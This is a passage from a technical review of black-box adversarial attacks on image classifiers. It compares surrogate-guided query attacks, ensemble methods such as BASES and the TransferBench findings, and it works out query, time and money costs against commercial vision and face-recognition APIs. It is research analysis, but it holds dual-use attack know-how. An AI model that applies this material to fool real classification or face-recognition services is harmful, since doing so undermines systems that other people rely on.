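| P-RGF, original settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, with ODS-RGF's settings | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| SimBA with ODS, original settings | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA with ODS, longer steps | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

GFCS succeeded on 98.6% to 99.9% of photographs. Without the fallback to ODS directions, it succeeded on only 58.55% against VGG-16, 75.90% against ResNet-50 and 38.25% against Inception-v3. The surrogate's gradient is enough for many photographs, but the attack needs the fallback to be reliable. Using four surrogates gives the attacker four gradients to try, which raised the success rate without the fallback to 80.20% against Inception-v3.

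The table also gives reason to doubt some earlier comparisons. P-RGF originally used 50 directions for each gradient estimate, while ODS-RGF used ten. When Lord and colleagues gave P-RGF the same settings as ODS-RGF, most of ODS-RGF's lead disappeared, and P-RGF became faster on ResNet-50. For SimBA with ODS, increasing the step length from 0.2 to 2 cut the median query count to about an eighth. These settings are unrelated to the quality of the prior, but they mattered more than the differences between some of the priors.

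Lord and colleagues take no position on whether a real attacker would have both a good surrogate and the victim model's scores. ResNet-152 has the same basic design as ResNet-50 and was trained on the same photographs. The median of four queries reflects how similar these two networks are, and an attacker can't expect so few against an unfamiliar model.

### Updating the surrogate from the answers

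P-RGF, ODS and GFCS leave the surrogate unchanged, although each query reveals something about the victim model. In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) use the victim's answers to retrain the surrogate.

The starting point is an attack called SimBA++, which alternates between the surrogate and the victim model. The attacker first runs ten steps of a transfer attack on the surrogate and checks the result with one query to the victim. The attacker then takes a number of SimBA steps, each of which brightens or darkens a small blurred spot. The spots are chosen at random, but pixels where the surrogate's gradient is large are more likely to be picked. After about 20 rounds, the attacker runs the transfer attack again from the current image, which helps if the search is stuck.

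The full method, LeBA, adds the learning. Suppose the attacker changes a picture from x to x′, and the victim model's probability for the correct label changes from P(x) to P(x′). A surrogate S with the right gradient would satisfy

$$\nabla_x \log S(x)\cdot(x'-x) \approx \gamma\left[\log P(x') - \log P(x)\right]$$

where γ allows for a difference in scale between the two models. After every 24 queries, the attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the difference between the two sides, and also to bring S closer to P. The second goal is ordinary copying, as in extraction. The first trains the gradient itself, and it contributed more to the result.

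Lord and colleagues measured how much LeBA gains from training its surrogate. They let LeBA train the surrogate on 1,000 photographs, then froze it and attacked 2,000 others. With its surrogate frozen, LeBA differs from SimBA++ only in the surrogate's weights. LeBA needed a median of 8 queries on VGG-16, compared with 30 for SimBA++, and 27 on Inception-v3, compared with 59. GFCS needed fewer still on both models, using a surrogate from a public library that had not been trained for the attack.

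These medians leave out the queries that LeBA made during training. An attacker who wanted to attack those 1,000 photographs anyway wastes no queries on training, because LeBA attacks each picture as it trains. An attacker with only one target picture would have to make the training queries first.

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya and colleagues had also tried tuning their surrogates on the victim model's responses, but found no general benefit. LeBA may succeed because it trains the surrogate's gradient as well as its output, and the attack relies on the gradient.

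### Surrogate gradients when the victim returns only a label

An attacker who sees only labels can still use ODS directions. Tashiro and colleagues replaced the random noise in Boundary Attack, a random walk along the decision boundary, with these directions. After 10,000 queries against ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 distance from the original image was 0.57 with ODS and 4.30 with random noise in untargeted attacks, and 3.76 and 27.05 in targeted ones. HopSkipJump, which uses no surrogate, reached 1.79 in untargeted attacks and 18.25 in targeted ones.

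They repeated the test with surrogates trained on 100 ImageNet classes that included none of the classes under attack. The distances rose to 0.98 and 8.39, still smaller than HopSkipJump's. Surrogates evidently don't have to be trained on the attacked classes to supply useful directions, although these were trained on photographs of the same general kind.

*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) introduces SQBA, which uses the surrogate's gradients first and estimates gradients through queries only when progress stops. The attacker starts from an adversarial example crafted on the surrogate. At each step, the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient at several points between the original image and this example, and uses the gradient that brings the example closest to the original while keeping it misclassified. When the steps become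 very short, the attacker switches to HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, with a tenth of the usual number of random directions. With limits of 100 and 250 queries, SQBA succeeded about five times as often as the four label-only attacks in the comparison.

Prior-OPT, from Ma and colleagues, brings surrogates into ray search, where the attacker looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. It uses the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance as a prior. That distance comes from a binary search, which the attacker can't differentiate. Instead, the attacker finds the boundary on the surrogate offline, holds that distance fixed, and computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin with respect to the direction. This gradient points the same way as the gradient of the distance, because turning towards a closer boundary also lowers the margin at the fixed distance.

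A simple method would treat the prior like the random directions in Sign-OPT and learn only the sign of its slope. This wastes a good prior. Even if the surrogate's gradient were exactly right, it would get the same weight as each of the random directions, and the estimate's cosine with the true gradient would be only 1/√q, or 0.07 for 200 directions. Prior-OPT therefore combines the random directions into one vector by their signs, then measures the slopes along this vector and along the prior with binary searches. With one prior, the expected squared cosine is

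$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = a^2 + \frac{1-a^2}{d-1}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-2)+1\right)$$

A sign captures only about 2/π as much as an exact slope, so the prior replaces more random directions when the attack gets only signs than when it gets scores. At a = 0.1 and d = 150,528, it replaces about 2,360. The two binary searches take perhaps 40 queries.

PARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2025, adds the same kind of prior to their momentum method ARS-OPT. ARS-OPT scales up the whole gradient estimate to remove its bias, but PARS-OPT scales up only the part from random directions, because the attacker has already measured the part along the prior with a binary search. The attacker also uses some queries to estimate how much of the gradient the prior captures, and takes larger momentum steps when the prior captures more.

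Both papers fix the number of queries and report how close the adversarial image gets to the original. The table gives the average ℓ2 distances for attacks on Inception-v4, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 16.28 |
| Prior-OPT | 18.13 | 4.03 | 49.84 | 19.80 |
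| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 12.69 |
| PARS-OPT | 14.02 | 3.82 | 49.37 | 13.67 |

In untargeted attacks, the prior saved more than half of the queries. After 4,000 queries, the average distance was 6.80 for Prior-OPT and 6.31 for PARS-OPT, both lower than the methods without priors reached after 10,000. The saving was larger against CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PARS-OPT succeeded on 36.2% of photographs within 2,000 queries, while ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% within 10,000.

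In targeted attacks, the prior helped at first, but by 20,000 queries both methods did worse with it than without it. One likely reason is that a direction leading to "piano" on the victim model may lead to some other class on the surrogate. In that case, Ma and colleagues have the attacker choose a substitute target class for the surrogate, so the prior describes a different boundary. Xu and colleagues got their best targeted result on Inception-v4 without a surrogate. ARS-OPT, drawing its random directions from a coarse grid of 56 by 56 pixels, reached an average distance of 7.38 after 20,000 queries.

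An unsuitable surrogate can also weaken an untargeted attack. Against the transformer ViT, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate did better than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries, but worse from 5,000 onwards. According to the formula, a useless prior should do very little harm. In practice, the attacker spends queries on binary searches at every step, and small errors in the measured distances may give the prior too much weight.

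### Starting from a failed transfer

The surrogate can also supply the starting point for a query-based attack. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, the attacker first runs a transfer attack. If the resulting image doesn't fool the victim model, the attacker starts a score-based attack from it instead of from the original image. The reasoning is that similar models have similar decision boundaries, so a failed attempt is probably closer to the target class than the original was.

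Suya and colleagues tested all three uses of a surrogate and found that only this one helped generally. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it cut the average number of queries needed to attack ordinary models by more than 75%. On ImageNet, targeted transfer from a group of surrogates worked only 3.4% of the time, while the hybrid attack almost always succeeded.

They also considered an attacker who needs some adversarial examples but doesn't care which pictures they come from. If this attacker wants ten successes from 100 photographs, attacking the most promising ones first takes over 70% fewer queries than a random order. This doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified.

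In their later survey of black-box attacks, Suya and colleagues used the same idea to check ODS-RGF's results. Their combined attack, Hybrid-Square, crafted an adversarial example for each photograph on the four surrogates that ODS-RGF used, submitted it, and ran Square Attack, the random search with coloured squares, only if the transfer failed. The table adds the untargeted results that Tashiro and colleagues published for the other two attacks.

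| Attack | Surrogates | Average queries, untargeted | Average queries, targeted | Success rate, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 60 | 2,317 | 100% |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 78 | 1,242 | 97.7% |
| Hybrid-Square | Four | Not reported | 117 | 100% |

The survey's figures for Square Attack and ODS-RGF are identical to Tashiro and colleagues' targeted results on ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, so the survey compares targeted attacks. In the untargeted setting, Square Attack already needed few queries, and ODS-RGF needed more despite using four surrogates.

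Hybrid-Square needed less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries and introduced no new theory. Both attacks used the same surrogates, but ODS-RGF started from the original photograph and queried the victim model at every stage of the search. On most photographs, the surrogates could apparently have supplied a complete adversarial example with only one query. Comparing ODS-RGF only with Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, made the elaborate prior look better than it was. GFCS did well for a similar reason, since it is essentially a transfer attack that checks every step against the victim model.

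The average of 117 also implies that transfer worked very well. If each failure had taken the usual 2,317 queries, at most about 5% of the photographs could have failed to transfer. That puts the success rate at roughly 95% or higher, compared with 3.4% in 2019. Transfer attacks had improved since then, partly because researchers had been stopping them too early and began running them for longer, which takes more computing time but no extra queries. In the survey's own targeted tests on another network, DenseNet-201, running one transfer attack for longer on the surrogates raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%.

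Surrogate directions may still be useful. The survey didn't test ODS-RGF from a transferred starting point, but Tashiro and colleagues found that when they ran a transfer attack first, it did about as well as TREMBA, then the leading surrogate-based attack. A better direction could still save queries on the photographs where transfer fails. There may be many more of these when the victim model is less like the surrogates, because ResNet-50 and all four surrogates are convolutional networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

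## Does the victim's feedback improve attacks built on several surrogates

Dozens of trained image classifiers are free to download, so an attacker can use several as surrogates. An adversarial example that fools several surrogates is more likely to fool another model, and attackers usually give every surrogate the same influence when crafting one. But the victim model may resemble some surrogates more than others, and the attacker doesn't know which. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) proposed using the victim's answers to adjust each surrogate's influence. Their attack, BASES, needed two or three queries on average for a targeted attack, while the best earlier hybrid methods needed 70 to 100. In *TransferBench*, however, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) concluded that the victim's feedback adds little or nothing to attacks of this kind.

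### How BASES works

The attacker holds N surrogates and gives each a weight wᵢ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. To push a picture x towards the target class y\*, the attacker looks for the picture that minimizes the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses within the perturbation limit:

$$x^*(w) = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L_i(x', y^*)$$

The loss Lᵢ is surrogate i's highest score for any other class minus its score for the target class, so it is negative once that surrogate is fooled. The attacker only approximates the minimum, with ten steps of projected gradient descent. This is the inner loop, and it needs no queries. The outer loop adjusts the weights:

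1. The attacker gives every surrogate the weight 1/N, runs the inner loop and submits the resulting picture.
2. If the picture fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and makes two new sets of weights, one with that surrogate's weight raised by 0.005 and one with it lowered by 0.005. Both sets are rescaled to add up to 1.
3. For each set, the attacker takes ten more gradient steps, starting from the last picture kept, and queries the victim model with the result.
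4. The attacker keeps the weights and the picture that gave the lower loss on the victim model, then returns to step 2 with another surrogate.

The attack stops when a picture works or after 50 queries. It needs the victim model's scores, because step 4 compares losses.

Searching over weights takes few queries because there is only one weight per surrogate. With 20 surrogates, the attacker can test every weight in both directions with 40 queries. Testing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture the same way would take 301,056. By the q/d rule for random directions, measuring one direction gives an expected squared cosine with the true gradient of 1/20 for weights and 1/150,528 for pixels. The attack still changes the whole picture, but it does so using the surrogates' gradients, which the attacker computes offline.

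The drawback is that the attacker can only find images that some mixture of the surrogates would produce. If none of these fools the victim model, more queries won't help. Cai and colleagues therefore say that the surrogates must be diverse, which is easy to arrange for image classification but may not be for other tasks.

The attacker also needs more computing time. On one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, each query took about 2.4 seconds to prepare with four surrogates, 9.6 seconds with ten and 18 seconds with 20. A full run of 50 queries with 20 surrogates would take 15 minutes.

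### Results on ImageNet and Google Cloud Vision

Cai and colleagues tested BASES on 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs from a 2017 competition, which had assigned each one a target class. The victim models and the 20 surrogates came from Torchvision, a public library of trained networks. The ℓ∞ limit was 16/255. The other attacks in the table could use up to 500 queries per photograph. ODS and GFCS take their search directions from surrogate gradients, while TREMBA searches over the inputs of a generator network trained on four surrogates.

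| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 49.0%, 261 queries | 49.7%, 266 queries | 42.7%, 270 queries |
| TREMBA | 89.2%, 92 | 90.5%, 70 | 85.1%, 100 |
| GFCS | 89.1%, 101 | 95.2%, 76 | 92.9%, 86 |
| BASES | 95.9%, 3.0 | 99.4%, 1.8 | 99.7%, 1.8 |

The choice of target class made only a modest difference to these targeted attacks. Against DenseNet-121, BASES still succeeded 97% of the time, with 2.2 queries on average, when the target was the class to which the victim model assigned the lowest probability.

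Much of BASES's lead over GFCS comes from how the two attacks begin. Both had the same 20 surrogates, but GFCS starts from the original photograph and changes it in small steps, using one surrogate per query. BASES's first query is already a finished transfer attack on all 20. These first images, made with equal weights and no feedback, fooled DenseNet-121 75.5% of the time.

BASES worked better with more surrogates. On a sample of 100 photographs, its success rate against DenseNet-121 was 98% with 10 surrogates and 100% with 20. With four, all three victim models were harder to fool, although the success rate still rose quickly over the first queries.

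Feedback could improve untargeted attacks only slightly, because the first picture BASES tried already succeeded more than 94% of the time. With feedback, BASES succeeded on at least 99.8% of photographs, using 1.2 queries on average.

The test on Google Cloud Vision was also untargeted. Cai and colleagues chose 100 photographs that the service labelled correctly and lowered the limit to 12/255. BASES changed the top label on 91% of them, with 2.9 queries on average. The figure reported for TREMBA in a similar test was eight. The surrogates were trained only on ImageNet's classes, not Google's much longer list of labels, so the altered pictures evidently transferred across label sets. However, any new top label counted as a success, as in Liu and colleagues' tests of commercial services. The result also doesn't show how much the feedback contributed, because Cai and colleagues don't say how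 many attacks succeeded on the first query.

### What TransferBench found

Brau and colleagues identified three flaws in how researchers had tested attacks like BASES. The surrogates were often too similar to the victim model, the victim models had no defences, and nobody had checked whether the queries were needed to refine the attack. The attacks also differed in how many surrogates they used, with BASES using 20 and most of the other attacks in the comparison using three or four.

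Their benchmark covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in three types of scenario. The surrogates belong to the same family of networks as the victim model in the homogeneous scenario and to other families in the heterogeneous one. The third scenario is also homogeneous but includes victim models hardened against adversarial examples. There are 17 settings according to the paper's abstract, but 16 according to the project page by Brau and colleagues.

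The benchmark also adds the baselines that earlier studies left out. Some never query the victim model while crafting the picture. The most important is the "naive average", which gives every surrogate the same fixed weight.

Brau and colleagues found that refining the attack with queries never beat the naive average. An attacker did better by querying the victim model only to check for success than by also updating the weights. Success depended mainly on the surrogates, and was high when they came from the victim model's family but fell sharply when they didn't. They are slightly more cautious in the abstract, where they write that refinement offers "little to no benefit", which leaves room for small gains in some settings.

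An attacker who uses the victim's answers only to check for success could do better than one who uses them to guide the attack, because the first can submit a new picture with every query, for example after running the attack on the surrogates a little longer each time. BASES uses two queries per round on pictures that differ only because one weight differs slightly, and then discards one of them. With the same number of queries, the attacker who only checks for success gets through about twice as many stages of the attack.

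The benchmark tests many methods under shared conditions, so it doesn't by itself explain the large gains BASES made in its original tests. Against VGG-19, its success rate rose from 54% at the first query to 96% after 50. Either the feedback helped in that experiment or something else improved at the same time.

### Repeated tries and longer runs

As BASES makes more queries, it adjusts the weights, but it also submits more pictures and takes more gradient steps on the surrogates. Step 3 continues from the last picture kept, so a picture submitted in round 24 has had 250 gradient steps, compared with ten for the first. Suya and colleagues' survey showed that longer runs alone can make a large difference. Cai and colleagues' comparisons don't include an attack that keeps equal weights and runs as long as BASES.

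Their figures do show when the later successes came. Against DenseNet-121, 75.5% of photographs succeeded at the first query and 99.4% succeeded in total, with an average of 1.8 queries. The photographs that failed at first must therefore have succeeded after this many queries on average:

$$\frac{1.8\times 99.4 - 1\times 75.5}{99.4-75.5} \approx 4.3$$

The fourth and fifth queries belong to the second round. By then, the attacker has changed only two of the 20 surrogates' weights, each by a tenth of its value, so the search over mixtures of surrogates has hardly begun. But the number of gradient steps has already tripled, from ten to 30.

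Even a full run doesn't change the weights much. The attacker completes 24 rounds in 50 queries, so if they take the surrogates in turn, each weight changes once or twice. A weight that starts at 0.05 ends between about 0.04 and 0.06.

How much this alters the picture depends on how different the surrogates' gradients are. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, measured average cosines of about 0.006 between the gradients of different networks, so they are almost perpendicular. If 20 perpendicular gradients have the same length, their sum with weights of 0.05 has length 0.05√20. Changing one weight by 0.005 then turns the sum by about

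$$\frac{0.005}{0.05\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.022 \text{ radians}$$

or 1.3 degrees. Changing all 20 weights by that amount, some up and some down, turns it by about 6 degrees. Real gradients have unequal lengths, so some weights matter more than this and others less. Small differences can also grow over ten gradient steps, which would make the two pictures in a pair more useful as separate tries, but that benefit doesn't depend on choosing the right weights.

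Two of Cai and colleagues' own tests support the same conclusion. In one, they varied the size of the weight change from 0.001 (2% of a weight's starting value) to 0.02 (40%), and the attack worked about equally well throughout. If finding the right mixture were important, a twentyfold difference in the speed of the search ought to affect how well the attack works.

In the other test, Cai and colleagues gave the attacker the exact gradient of the victim model's loss with respect to all the weights given to the surrogates. This did no better than using queries to change one weight at a time. They conclude that the query method is as good as a full gradient update. That may be right, but the same result would be expected if the weights hardly mattered.

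### Tries without steering

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment Cai and colleagues designed for victim models that return only labels. BASES can't compare losses with only labels, so the attacker runs it against a stand-in, VGG-19, and stores every picture it produces. The attacker then submits the stored pictures to the victim in order until one works. The attacker uses the victim's answers only to check whether each picture works, not to create the next one.

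It worked about as well as the steered attack. On 100 photographs, the targeted success rate was close to 100% against five of the six victim models. Against the sixth, a vision transformer called ViT-L/16, the first picture succeeded 18% of the time and the whole sequence 63%.

The stored pictures were made with the surrogates' weights adjusted to suit VGG-19, which is a very different kind of network from the transformer ViT-L/16. That adjustment probably doesn't explain a gain of 45 points on ViT-L/16. More tries and longer runs are likelier causes.

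This gain can be compared with the one against VGG-19 by counting how many independent tries would match each. The unsteered sequence succeeded 63% of the time on ViT-L/16, the same as five independent tries with an 18% chance each. BASES, steered by direct feedback, succeeded 96% of the time on VGG-19, the same as four independent tries with a 54% chance each (1 − 0.46⁴).

The real tries weren't independent, so dozens of queries were equivalent to only four or five independent ones. The calculation shows that repeated tries could account for the whole rise from 54% to 96% on VGG-19, and the rise is no larger than the one observed on a victim model that gave no guidance. The calculation can't rule out that steering also helped.

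Some evidence suggests that the surrogates' weights can matter. Cai and colleagues mapped the victim model's loss for mixtures of three surrogates, from full weight on one to full weight on another. For many photographs, some mixtures fooled the victim model and others didn't. An attacker might benefit from finding the weights that work, but with 20 surrogates and steps of 0.005, BASES stays close to equal weights.

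ViT-L/16 would have been a good victim model for testing whether feedback helps, because one of the 20 surrogates, ViT-B/16, is a smaller version of it and the other 19 are convolutional networks. If feedback helps against any victim, it should help against this one, by raising the weight of ViT-B/16. In the replay experiment, however, the feedback came from VGG-19, so the attacker had no reason to raise that weight. Even with scores from ViT-L/16 itself, an attacker who takes the surrogates in turn could have raised it only from 0.05 to about 0.06 within 50 queries.

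### Surrogates that resemble the victim

The success rate rises after the first query because the attack gets repeated tries. On the first query, the targeted attack already succeeds 54% or 75.5% of the time, although targeted transfer rarely worked in Suya and colleagues' 2019 tests on ImageNet. The perturbation limit of 16/255 and the choice of surrogates help explain this high starting rate.

All three victim models in the main test had close relatives among the 20 surrogates. VGG-19 had VGG-13 and VGG-16, DenseNet-121 had DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201, and ResNeXt-50 had ResNeXt-101 and several of the ResNets its design is based on. In the replay experiment, the five victim models that were almost always fooled also had relatives in the ensemble, such as ConvNeXt-Small for ConvNeXt-Base.

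The effect of ensemble size is hard to interpret because Cai and colleagues always enlarged the ensemble in the same order. The first four surrogates included no DenseNet, the first ten included one, and the full set included two. The improvement against DenseNet-121 could come from having more surrogates, more DenseNets, or both.

Larger ensembles improve attacks even without feedback. Yang and colleagues tested equal-weight ensembles without any feedback, in untargeted attacks at a limit of 16/255. With a standard attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps, going from four surrogates to 20 raised average success across eight victim models from 72.6% to 93.2%. Against the transformer ViT-B, success rose from 54.7% to 85.5%, although all the surrogates were convolutional networks. Picking four of the 20 surrogates at random for each gradient step averaged 88.4%, with about a fifth of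 the computing time and memory of using all 20. An attacker can therefore get a large part of the benefit of a big ensemble without sending any queries before the final submission.

A surrogate closely related to the victim can help more than a large ensemble or feedback. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran untargeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 at a much tighter limit of 4/255, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. BASES, with ten surrogates, succeeded 81.08% of the time, while LGV, a pure transfer attack, succeeded 90.11%. LGV crafts its images on variants of a single network, here a WideResNet-50, which is a wider version of the victim model.

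The same study lets us directly compare more feedback with better surrogates. Against a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, BASES succeeded on about 3% of photographs at a limit of 4/255. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the number of queries, apparently at a limit of 16/255, the success rate rose only from 13.76% to 14.05%.

Changing the surrogates had a much larger effect. Against Swin-L, a large transformer hardened with adversarial training and extensive data augmentation, BASES succeeded 1.26% of the time with ordinary surrogates and 12.55% with hardened ones. One of the hardened surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller version of the victim model with the same kind of training, so the gain may also come from the similarity between the two models. But hardened surrogates cut BASES's success against the ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.08% to 17.94%.

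These results fit TransferBench's finding that the choice of surrogates matters more than the method of refinement. They also suggest that an attacker who doesn't know whether the victim model is hardened could better use the first few queries to submit one picture crafted on ordinary surrogates and another crafted on hardened ones, and see which works. BASES can't easily make such a large change, because it moves one weight by 0.005 at a time. Djilani and colleagues recommend choosing surrogates according to how robust the victim model appears to be, but didn't test a way to find that out with a handful of queries.

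*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider lack of standard criteria for evaluating transfer attacks, which can bias the results. For attacks with feedback, a fair comparison would give both versions the same surrogates, number of gradient steps and number of submissions, and let only one update its weights. An average of 1.8 queries can't show whether feedback helps, because most of the successful attacks worked on the first picture, before the victim model had returned anything.

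## Query budgets, rate limits and unequal costs

An attacker can reuse an extracted surrogate across images but has to start a direct attack from scratch for each one. Which approach needs fewer queries therefore depends mainly on how many adversarial examples the attacker wants.

### The break-even point

Let E be the number of extraction queries, p the share of pictures crafted on the surrogate that fool the victim model, and c the number of queries that a direct attack takes per success. An attacker with a surrogate submits 1/p finished pictures per success on average, so N successes take E + N/p queries. A direct attacker needs cN. The two totals are equal when

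$$N = \frac{E}{c - 1/p}$$

and beyond that number extraction takes fewer queries.

Papernot and colleagues used E = 6,400 queries to copy a digit classifier. Suya and colleagues report in their survey that DisGUIDE, which extracts a model without any real pictures, needs at least 4 million on CIFAR-10. The same survey gives c as 2,317 queries for Square Attack and 117 for Hybrid-Square, which tries a transfer attack first. The table shows the number of successes at which extraction starts to take fewer queries in total than direct attacks. It uses p = 0.787, the transfer rate of the surrogate that Papernot and colleagues trained on trackpad digits.

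| Extraction queries | Direct attack takes 2,317 | Direct attack takes 117 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3 successes | 56 successes |
| 4 million | 1,728 successes | 34,564 successes |

These figures only illustrate how the formula behaves, because the direct attacks were targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs, while the extractions copied much simpler classifiers. Suya and colleagues warn that the older extraction methods fail on complex image classification, so the top row is probably not achievable for a model like ResNet-50.

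CIFAR-10 allows a fairer comparison. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, ran the untargeted Square Attack on a ResNet-18 with a limit of 8/255. It succeeded in all 100 trials and took 63 queries on average. Shi and colleagues first trained their surrogate on artificial pictures and reached a transfer rate of 98.68% at the same limit after 150,000 queries that returned scores. Extraction would therefore need about 2,400 successes to match Square Attack's average number of queries per success. An extraction that took 4 million queries would need about 64,000 successes, even if every picture transferred. The two papers attacked different networks, but that can hardly account for such large numbers.

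The value of c has to include the queries that a direct attacker wastes on failures, which published averages usually leave out. If an attack succeeds on a share s of pictures with q queries on average, and gives up on the others after Q queries, then

$$c = q + \frac{1-s}{s}\,Q$$

For untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a cap of 10,000 queries, counting the queries spent on failures raises the average per successful attack from 1,735 to about 4,590 for NES, which failed on 22.2% of photographs. For Square Attack, which almost never failed, the average rises only from 197 to 227. Compared with an unreliable direct attack, a surrogate therefore starts saving queries much sooner than the published averages suggest.

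### When extraction does not pay

Extraction never saves queries if 1/p is at least c, since each success then takes at least as many submissions as a direct attack takes queries. When direct attacks take many queries, a low transfer rate is enough. At c = 2,317, extraction can save queries with a transfer rate of only 0.05%. The rate must be much higher when direct attacks take few queries. DPAttack, which prepares a pattern of noise in advance, took about 20 queries on commercial labelling services, so p must exceed about 5% there. Even with perfect transfer, the surrogate saves only about 19 queries per success, and an extraction of 6,400 queries breaks even at about 337 successes.

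An attacker can also download a ready-made surrogate instead of extracting one. E is then zero, so the attacker saves queries from the first success as long as 1/p is below c. If a good surrogate is available, extracting a new one is worthwhile only if it transfers much better. In the untargeted tests of BASES, an attack that uses 20 downloaded surrogates, success took 1.2 queries on average. Each success needs at least one query, so an extracted surrogate could save at most 0.2 queries per success, and recovering 6,400 extraction queries would take at least 32,000 successes.

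Improving a surrogate that already transfers fairly well is rarely worth the extra queries. When Shi and colleagues raised their extraction budget from 10,000 queries to 200,000, the transfer rate rose from 68.79% to 99.32%, which reduced the average number of submissions per success from 1.45 to 1.01. An attacker who would accept any successful image would need about 425,000 successes before the saved submissions made up for the extra 190,000 queries.

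If the owner replaces the victim model, the surrogate's transfer rate may drop and the attacker may have to spend part or all of E again. This is more likely to happen before the attacker breaks even if the break-even point is 34,564 successes than if it is three.

Model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct the faces in a recognition model's training data, can also require some queries once in advance and others for each target. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists both counts for each method. RLBMI takes 80,000 queries per face and none in advance, while Mirror takes 100,000 in advance and 20,000 per face. RLBMI therefore needs fewer queries for one face (80,000 against 120,000) but more for ten (800,000 against 300,000). The paper's own method trains a surrogate with 2,500 queries and then takes 1,000 per face, so it needs fewer than either even for one face.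 Advance queries are a disadvantage for small jobs only if they are numerous compared with the queries a direct attack needs for one success.

### One particular picture or any of many

The formula assumes that the attacker can discard an image that fails and try another. This is true for a spammer with thousands of interchangeable advertisements, but not for someone who wants a face-recognition system to accept one particular photograph.

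For an attacker who needs particular pictures, a low transfer rate is much more serious. Suppose that the attacker submits one transferred picture for each original and attacks the original directly if it fails. Each picture then takes 1 + (1 − p)c queries on average, which saves pc − 1 compared with a direct attack alone. Extraction now breaks even at

$$N_{\text{particular}} = \frac{E}{pc - 1} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{E}{c - 1/p}$$

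pictures. This is 1/p times the earlier number. At p = 0.787 the difference hardly matters. At p = 0.034, the rate of targeted transfer on ImageNet in Suya and colleagues' 2019 experiments, an extraction of 6,400 queries would break even after three successes if any pictures will do, and after 83 if the attacker needs particular ones (with c = 2,317).

The second formula assumes that pictures that fail to transfer are no harder to attack directly than the rest. They probably are harder, because some pictures lie far from every model's decision boundary. But the attacker can start the direct attack from the failed adversarial picture, which saved queries in the 2019 experiments. These two effects have opposite influences on the number of queries needed, and it isn't clear which is larger.

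For a single picture, extraction takes fewer queries only if E is less than pc − 1. None of the extractions above comes close to that, so extracting a surrogate to attack one picture makes sense only if the attacker has another reason to avoid direct queries on it, such as a penalty for queries that the victim classifies as bad.

### Time and money

Commercial vision services publish their prices and rate limits, so a query count is easy to convert into money and time. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists the first 1,000 label detections each month as free, further detections up to 5 million at $1.50 per thousand, and any beyond that at $1.00 per thousand. In Oracle's example, a customer classifies a million images for $250, or $0.25 per thousand. Li and colleagues assume that commercial face recognition costs at least $0.001 per call.

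According to Google Cloud, the standard rate limit on Cloud Vision is 1,800 label detections a minute per project, or 30 a second. A request can contain up to 16 images, but the service counts each image separately, so batching doesn't raise the limit. Customers can request a higher limit.

Face recognition tends to be slower. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, give these limits:

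- Azure Face allows 20 calls a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on its paid tiers.
- Amazon Rekognition allows 25 to 100 calls a second for operations such as detecting faces, depending on the region, and 5 a second for operations on stored collections of faces.
- Face++ starts at about 3 calls a second on its commercial plans, a figure that comes from a consultancy's website and not from Face++ itself.

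The Amazon figures are also only defaults. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas*, they apply per account, and customers can ask AWS to raise them for one operation in one region at a time.

The next table converts the four query counts from the break-even example, assuming that the attacker sends queries as fast as the limit allows.

| Queries | Time at 10 a second | Time at Google's 30 a second | Price at $0.001 each | Price of Google's label detection |
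|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 12 seconds | 4 seconds | $0.12 | Free |
| 2,317 | 3.9 minutes | 1.3 minutes | $2.32 | $1.98 |
| 6,400 | 11 minutes | 3.6 minutes | $6.40 | $8.10 |
| 4 million | 4.6 days | 37 hours | $4,000 | About $6,000 |

At these prices, money barely limits a modern direct attack on one picture. The free monthly allowance would cover DPAttack's 20 queries 50 times, whereas the label-only attack of 2018, with its median of 2.7 million queries, would cost about $4,050 per picture at Google's price. Price matters more for extraction without real pictures. A company could afford the ten-million-query runs on CIFAR-10, which would cost about $12,500 at Google's price, but the return is poor because the surrogate is only 80% to 85% accurate on ten classes of tiny photographs.

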